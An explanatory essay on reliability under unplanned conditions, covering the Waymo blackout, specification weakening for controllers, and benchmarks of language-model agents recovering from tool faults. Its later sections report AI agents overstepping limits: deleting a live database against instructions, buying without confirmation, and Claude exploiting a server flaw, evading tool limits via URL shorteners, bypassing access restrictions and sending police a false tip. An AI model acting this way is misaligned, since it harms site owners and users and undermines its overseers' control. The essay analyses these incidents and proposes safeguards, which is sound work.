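The same staff may be more than adequate on an ordinary day. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any given minute. If the cars need help independently, about eight will need it at once on average, and more than 20 will need it in only about one minute in 10,000, so a company could reasonably consider staff for 20 sufficient. But if a blackout causes half the cars to need help at the same time, 400 requests arrive at once, and a fallback sized for independent events fails.

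In San Francisco, the blackout affected several fallbacks at once. It caused the cars to send requests for help, and the surge in requests slowed responses on the emergency hotline, according to SFCTA's summary. Waymo's facilities also lost power, so it had begun calling cars back to the depot at about 3 pm. Each fallback might have worked well if it had been the only one under strain.

The law professor Bryant Walker Smith points out that if the blackout had also stopped wireless communication, remote staff could not have reached the cars at all. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he also suspects that companies in the industry manage their queues of requests poorly. Pictures from that night showed Waymo cars blocking other Waymo cars. In such a jam, answering the other cars may not help until staff free the one at the front, so a system that treats each request separately can waste much of its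 capacity.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and that they worked well in smaller outages. An employee told the hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The company also found that the utility's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

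Waymo has since made two changes to reduce the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now alerts staff so they can respond sooner. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out so that cars there need less help. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, as saying that during a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out" to remote staff at dark lights. The company also promised to keep a line of communication with the city open during large events.

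Reducing the number of requests is probably a better remedy than hiring enough people for the worst day, since Waymo has only about 70 remote assistants. The thousands of successful crossings suggest that many of the requests were unnecessary. But the confirmation was also a safety check, and the change removes it when junctions are most confusing. Outsiders can't easily judge whether the new arrangements are enough, because Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many cars there are for each remote assistant, or how long stalled cars had blocked traffic.

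The region marking also deals with only one cause. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reported that Waymo cars were involved in gridlock during the city's holiday celebrations on 4 July 2026, and that the mayor asked for statewide rules for driverless cars during major events and emergencies. Later that month, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reported a proposal for federal standards to keep driverless taxis from blocking emergency workers.

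### Is a stopped car in a safe state?

Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who warned about the heavy tail of rare hazards, told Fortune that the blackout did not seem to expose a software failure in the cars. He called it an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not deal with so many cars needing help at once. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the cars began to have trouble. By its own account, the company did so about 55 minutes after requests surged. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of driverless taxis blocking the roads.

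This seems right about the delay. But the cars' software may also have been at fault, because somebody had decided that a car should wait for its answer at the junction rather than, for example, turn right and park.

SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't complete its trip. Smith has argued for four years that the definition should require a minimum level of safety. Without one, a company could claim that a car stopped in the middle of a junction has reached a minimal risk condition.

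The floor would affect how regulators classify the cars. A level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 car may rely on a person to take over. If a Waymo car keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote staff, Smith would call it level 4. If it pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks level 3 is arguably the better description.

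Whether a stop is safe also depends on how many other cars are stopping. One car that waits two minutes at a quiet junction causes little harm, but fifty doing so on the routes to a fire could cause much more, even if each stop might be acceptable alone. A definition of a safe stop that covers only individual cars would leave out this combined effect, so Smith also wants companies and local officials to plan together for overwhelmed remote staff, lost communications and blocked roads.

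### Lowering the goals

A car that can't finish its trip might still be able to keep a junction clear. To lower its goals in this way, a system needs a way to decide which goals to give up. *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, September 2026) presents a method for controllers built automatically from a written specification.

The specification consists of assumptions about what the environment will do and guarantees about what the controller must do. If a suitable controller exists, the computer can build one that provably keeps every guarantee as long as the assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the proof no longer applies and the controller may do anything.

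One of their examples is a pump that removes water from a mine. Two of its guarantees are

□(high water → pump on)

□(methane → pump off)

where the box again means "at all times". The second rule exists because running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. The two rules are compatible only because the engineers also assumed that high water and methane never occur together. One day they do, and no controller can obey both rules.

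The simplest repair is to delete the broken assumption and then as few guarantees as possible, but here that leaves only bad controllers. The computer can delete the methane rule and satisfy the remaining rules by running the pump continuously, or it can delete the water rule and leave the pump off for good.

Georgescu and colleagues weaken the rules rather than delete them. The water rule could become

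□(high water and no methane → pump on)

The pump then works as before, except that it stays off when both dangers are present. Their program can weaken a rule in three ways. It can add a condition to the "if" part, as here, add an alternative to the "then" part, or replace "immediately" with "eventually".

The program first weakens the broken assumption just enough to allow what happened. It then checks whether any controller can still keep all the guarantees. If none can, it works out how the environment could force a violation, weakens the guarantees to permit that behaviour, and checks again. It tries many such series of weakenings and keeps the results with the strongest guarantees.

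It also tries to weaken the assumptions as little as possible, although engineers usually consider a controller more robust if it relies on weaker assumptions. Georgescu and colleagues argue that one unexpected event is too little evidence for a large change to the assumptions about the environment. If the program weakens them too much in the wrong direction, the next unexpected event may force it to give up guarantees it could have kept.

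The preference works well in the example of a chip component that grants two devices access to a shared connection. The engineers had assumed that the connection would never lock, but it did. An earlier repair method discarded both this assumption and the rule against granting access during a lock. The new method can instead assume that the connection always becomes available again eventually, so the component can still meet all its guarantees just by waiting.

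In all five small case studies, the new method found a better specification than the method that only deletes rules, which lost some guarantees in three of them. Georgescu and colleagues report in their summary of results that the new method kept all the original guarantees in every case, but elsewhere they describe weakening the mine pump's guarantees. The second account fits the example better, since a pump can't be on and off at once. Deleting rules is also a crude alternative, and the comparison covers the written rules, not how the resulting controllers perform in a real mine.

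Logic alone can't rank every option. Nothing in the two formulas indicates that an explosion is worse than a flood, so Georgescu and colleagues leave the choice between competing guarantees to people who know the system. Smith's floor would settle one such choice for driverless cars by identifying a guarantee that a car may not give up.

Based on these results, Georgescu and colleagues argue that designers should treat partial failure as a certainty, and they redefine robustness as the ability to salvage as many goals as possible in any environment. This is close to what Woods calls graceful extensibility. For the blackout, how many of their goals the cars could salvage is a better question than whether they could handle dark signals. But this kind of robustness is hard to measure, because nobody can test a system in every environment, and salvaging the most goals has no single meaning when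 goals conflict.

Speed is a more immediate problem. For the mine pump, the program examined 4,571 candidate specifications, 3,762 of which some controller could satisfy, before it settled on one. Georgescu and colleagues say this is too slow to use during operation. Engineers would have to guess which assumptions might fail and prepare the weaker specifications in advance. If nobody guessed the failure, the method could still help afterwards, but the mine would need some other response in the meantime.

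### What self-adaptation adds

The feedback loop of a self-adaptive system can choose among prepared responses while the system runs. Hezavehi and colleagues note that the loop can also lower the system's goals if the system can no longer meet them.

The main benefit of an automated loop is speed. In San Francisco, the surge in requests was measurable almost an hour before Waymo suspended service. A loop that monitored the request queue could have stopped sending cars into the area within minutes, and directed those already there to park before they reached a junction where the traffic lights were out. Waymo's new alert and region marking are parts of such a loop, but people still make the decision between the two steps.

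The weakness, as with the video-streaming service, is that engineers designed the loop for changes they anticipated. Waymo's alert counts requests about dark signals, so it might miss 300 cars that stopped in thick smoke and sent a different kind of request. An alert based on the number of cars waiting for any reason would cover more causes, including some that nobody has thought of, because it measures their common effect. Even then, the prepared response might not suit the cause. Parking the cars is a good response to a blackout but may be a bad one in a wildfire, when people need clear streets to leave.

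Researchers have tried to make the choice of response more flexible. Hezavehi and colleagues describe work by Kinneer and others that uses an evolutionary search to adapt old plans to needs the designers did not expect. Such a search can combine known actions in new ways, but it can't add an action that the system has no means to carry out. It also needs a model that predicts reasonably well what each plan will do in the new conditions.

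The loop can also fail along with the system it is meant to protect. A message that marks a region as blacked out has to reach the cars, and the same power cut could disable the wireless network that carries it. If a message marked the wrong district, every car there might stop asking for confirmation at the same time, and the adaptation would become a shared cause of failure. Cloudflare's staged releases reduce this kind of risk by trying a change on a small part of the network first, but a fleet in an emergency may not have time for that.

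## How do language-model agents handle errors and situations nobody planned for?

Waymo's region marking and the mine pump's weaker rules help only with problems that somebody anticipated. A language-model agent can sometimes work out a response after a problem occurs. An agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop. A tool is any function the developers let the model use, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. The model receives a task and a description of each tool, then writes a request to use one of them. An ordinary program, the runtime, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes its next request. The loop ends when the model writes a reply that contains no tool request.

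A language-model agent receives error messages the same way it receives any other result. In conventional software, a programmer has to write code to handle each kind of error, and mistakes in that code caused most of the catastrophic failures that Yuan and colleagues studied. When Cloudflare's proxy received a file with too many features, it could only stop, as its code specified. An agent in the same position would read that the file was over the limit. It might then find the duplicates and go back to the previous file, although nobody had written a handler for this. But it might also delete features that the bot detector needed.

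### A refund that times out

Suppose a shop's agent has to refund a customer £40 for a broken kettle. It calls the refund tool, and after 30 seconds the runtime reports a timeout. The error message is the same whether the request never reached the payment system or the system made the refund and its reply got lost. The table shows five things the agent could do next.

| Agent's next step | If the refund had not gone through | If it had |
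| --- | --- | --- |
| Looks up the order and retries only if it finds no refund | Customer gets £40 | Customer gets £40 |
| Retries at once | Customer gets £40 | Customer gets £80 |
| Says that it can't confirm the refund, and stops | Customer gets nothing yet, and knows it | Customer gets £40, but someone has to check |
| Says that the refund is complete | Customer gets nothing and expects £40 | Customer gets £40 |
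| Issues £40 of store credit instead | Customer gets credit that nobody authorised | Customer gets £40 and the credit |

Looking up the order before retrying is the best response, but it can still lead to a duplicate refund if the payment system is only slow and the first refund isn't in the records yet.

Agents have taken unauthorised actions in real use, as in the last row. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions a coding assistant from Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that bought something without the user's confirmation.

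Lost replies are an old problem in conventional software, and the runtime can solve part of it without relying on the model. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested a runtime with three main safeguards against lost and repeated actions. It records each action in a ledger before sending it. It gives the action a fixed identifier so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore repeats, a property called idempotency. After a crash, it checks with the receiving system whether the action took place. When Xu dropped or delayed the reply to an action that had already taken effect, simpler runtimes repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, and the full runtime never did.

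When Xu tested the runtime without the final check, it still repeated no actions, but after all 100 crashes that followed a completed action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the kettle example, the shop would not pay twice, but nobody would know whether it had paid at all. The safeguards also slow the runtime, and the full version handled only about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one.

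Xu replayed previously recorded model responses, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do after reading the timeout message. This matters because the identifier protects only against a repeat of the same action. If the agent switches to store credit, the payment system receives a new action with a new identifier, so the protection doesn't apply.

### Experiments with broken tools

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as a file system, a travel agency and a share-trading account. Three of the six models reason at length before they answer. In most trials, one fault occurred partway through the task. The tool timed out, disappeared, rejected a parameter as if someone had renamed it, or returned a wrong value that looked normal, such as a number that was off by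 20% to 60% or a list with one item missing.

Another language model, which was not told whether there had been a fault, judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Kraishan then compared the final state of the simulated setting with its final state when the same agent did the same task without a fault.

| Fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run | Extra steps |
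| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% | 0.01 |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% | 0.53 |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% | 1.47 |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% | 1.85 |
| Wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% | 0.56 |

In the first row, two fault-free runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so a figure near 60% after a timeout is close to normal. Of the four faults, only the missing tool clearly reduced the agents' chance of finishing as usual. Retrying can't bring back a missing tool, so the agent has to find another way to do the job or give up.

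The wrong value seems harmless in the third column because Kraishan changed only what the agent read. Suppose a tool reports that a car has 60 litres of fuel when it has 40. If the agent passes this on to the driver, the simulated car's state is unaffected, but the driver now has false information. In 39% of the trials with a wrong value, the agent used or reported it as if nothing was wrong, which is called a silent failure.

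Some of them may have been unavoidable. An agent could notice 60 litres in a car with a 50-litre tank, but would have no reason to question 45 litres unless a later call returned a different figure. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs with the same fault and outcome can differ in whether the agent ever had access to information that would have exposed the error. The 58.8% therefore reflects both how well agents check results and how often checking could have helped. It also includes some false alarms, since agents reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked.

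Telling models to check their results did not help, and neither did using reasoning models. Kraishan told one pair of models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected, and they caught wrong values about as often as before. After a fault, the reasoning models changed their next action 10.4 percentage points more often than their counterparts but treated the result as a problem 9.3 points less often, and they recovered at about the same rate. Most of the clear evidence for these differences comes from the Qwen models, so they may not apply to reasoning models in general.

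Training may help more. Kraishan cites an earlier system, PALADIN, whose developers trained agents on examples of failed tool calls and raised the agents' recovery rate from 24% to 90%. That result concerns errors in running a tool, which are easier to recognise than wrong values that look plausible.

An agent needs to recover from faults very reliably to complete long tasks. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that tasks with more steps are more likely to meet a fault, because it and similar tests inject faults step by step. If each step has a 20% chance of a fault, a ten-step task has about an 89% chance of meeting at least one. An agent that recovers from 95% of faults would finish only about 90% of such tasks, even if it made no other mistakes.

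### Newer models and reworded tasks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds.

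They made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and measured

fault robustness = (success rate with faults) / (success rate without faults)

with a maximum of 1. An agent that completes 80% of tasks normally and 76% with faults scores 0.95. Most models scored close to the maximum. They also did so when the researchers changed the tools' interfaces, for example by renaming parameters or using a different date format.

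This agrees with Kraishan's finding that timeouts and renamed parameters do little lasting damage. A conventional program that expects a field called "date" usually fails when someone renames it "departure_date", but an agent can read the new name and carry on. Rabanser and colleagues caution that they tested only some of the changes that agents meet in practice. A score based on the overall success rate also does not measure how the agent recovered.

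Rewording the task caused more trouble than breaking the tools. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways meant to keep the same meaning, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Some models did noticeably worse on the reworded instructions, and the latest models were generally only a little less sensitive to rewording than earlier ones.

Rabanser and colleagues find this counterintuitive. One possible explanation is that the agent can see from an error message that something has gone wrong, while a reworded request gives no such sign. If the agent misreads the request, it will do the wrong task without any tool failing. Some of the rewritten instructions may also have changed the task slightly, in which case a lower score would not be the agent's fault.

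### Succeeding every time

A success rate doesn't show whether an agent will succeed again on the same task. If it succeeds on 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the probability of eight successes in a row is

0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

Researchers call this pass^8. They use pass@8 for the probability that at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, which here is almost 100%. Pass@8 is useful to a programmer who can test eight versions of some code and keep one that works. The shop with the refund agent needs pass^8, because later correct refunds don't undo a wrong one.

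Neither number can be calculated from the average success rate alone. Agent A, which succeeds 90% of the time on every task, has the same average as agent B, which always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average success rate | 90% | 90% |
| All eight attempts succeed | 43% | 90% |
| At least one of eight succeeds | almost 100% | 90% |
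| Consistency score | 0.64 | 1 |

The last row uses the measure of Rabanser and colleagues. They calculate (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of attempts that succeed, and average the results over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. Agent B is easier to manage, because its developers can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person.

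Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times and found low consistency in all the models. Where they could, they turned off the random word choice that normally makes a model's answers vary, but results still differed, perhaps because of rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic. The agents tended to use the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways to solve a task and so varies more between runs. If that is right, some of the inconsistency comes from the same flexibility that helps an agent work around a broken tool.

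### Has reliability kept up with capability?

Rabanser and colleagues combine consistency, robustness and the quality of an agent's confidence estimates into one reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose only slightly, although the models became much more accurate. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. They conclude that more capable models are not automatically more reliable, and that developers need to work on reliability directly.

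Agents can become much more dependable in the everyday sense while their reliability score stays flat, because the researchers designed the score to be separate from the success rate. A task that an agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent. If a newer model succeeds in three of five attempts at that task, the consistency score for the task falls from 1 to 0.04, even though most users would prefer the newer model. Pass^8, the chance of eight successes in a row, does rise with the success rate. It increases from 43% to 92% when an agent improves from 90% to 99% on every task.

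But users do need to know in advance when an agent will fail, and the score captures this. Recent models are better calibrated, so when they report 80% confidence in a task, they get it right about 80% of the time. They have not consistently improved at giving higher confidence to their successes than to their failures, and on GAIA some of the newest models were worse at this than earlier ones. An agent that can't tell its likely successes from its likely failures can't reliably decide when to hand a task to a person.

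The tests covered only two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and more capable models have come out since. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues seem right to call for more reliability when an agent acts alone than when a person reviews its work. A coding assistant that fails one time in ten can still save a programmer time, but a refund agent that fails as often would send many customers the wrong amount. In τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation, although the newest models broke the rules much less often overall.

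### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several cases in which its Claude models acted in ways the company did not intend on real websites and servers. It sorts the cases into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

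Anthropic calls most of these behaviours "persistence". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. This matches the last row of the refund table, where the agent reaches its goal by a route nobody approved.

The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was choosing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. It gave no description of a suspect but had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene.

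According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The tip therefore looks more like the result of a gap in the instructions than an attempt to work around them.

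Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than incidents it had reported in July and September. This seems right for the tip, which the police system marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. But that system prevented the harm, not Anthropic's monitoring. The failure was also silent, because a successfully submitted form returns no error. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

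The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also notified the agencies involved, briefed the White House and said it was changing its training. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, Сизов (2026) adds that Anthropic thinks its alignment training, which is meant to make models act as intended, is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use. Cutting off the internet is a broad fix, like taking Waymo's cars off freeways. It prevents these incidents in evaluations, but customers who want an agent to use the web can't adopt it.

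### When an error is really a restriction

Persistence and recovery are hard to separate because a fault and a restriction can produce the same error message. Suppose a tool returns "access denied". Trying another approved route to the data is helpful if a password has expired, but it is a violation if the owner doesn't want the agent to have the data. The message may not contain enough information to tell which is the case.

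Tests of recovery can reward the wrong response. Kraishan's agents had instructions to keep working towards the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, and they counted as recovered if they reached the usual final state. This scoring is reasonable for a simulated timeout. But if a tool had disappeared because someone had withdrawn permission to use it, an agent that worked around its absence would score just as well. A fairer test would include some obstacles that the agent ought to respect, and would count stopping there as a success.

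The flexibility also makes failures harder to list in advance. A programmer who writes three responses to a timeout can examine all three. An agent with twenty tools has 8,000 possible sequences of three calls, before counting the different arguments it could give each tool, and it may choose a different sequence on the next run. Most of these sequences are harmless or pointless, but engineers can't inspect them all. A web browser adds many more possible actions, because the agent can use the forms on every site it can reach.

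Using an agent is still worthwhile for ordinary faults. If it copes with nearly all timeouts and renamed fields, it prevents many failures that each used to need a separate handler. The case for using one is weaker where a single unauthorised action could do serious damage, because we can infer little from a high recovery rate about what the agent does when it fails to recover.

The runtime can reduce this risk without predicting what the agent will try. In Xu's experiment, a runtime that checked permissions before sending each action blocked all 100 unauthorised actions, while a runtime without the check let all 100 through. Like the monitor in a Simplex architecture, the check is a simple program that limits a component nobody can verify. Somebody has to decide what the agent may do, and a list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones because it blocks anything nobody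 thought of.

Engineers can also limit the effects of an agent's calls. For example, the shop's runtime could block any call that would bring the total refunds and store credit for an order above what the customer paid. This would stop the double refund, the unauthorised credit on top of a refund, and any other sequence of calls that would pay out too much. It would still allow store credit in place of a refund, so the shop would need a separate rule for that.

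Such limits also block some useful behaviour. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the false tip, but it would have stopped the agent from looking up a train time, because a search box is usually a form.
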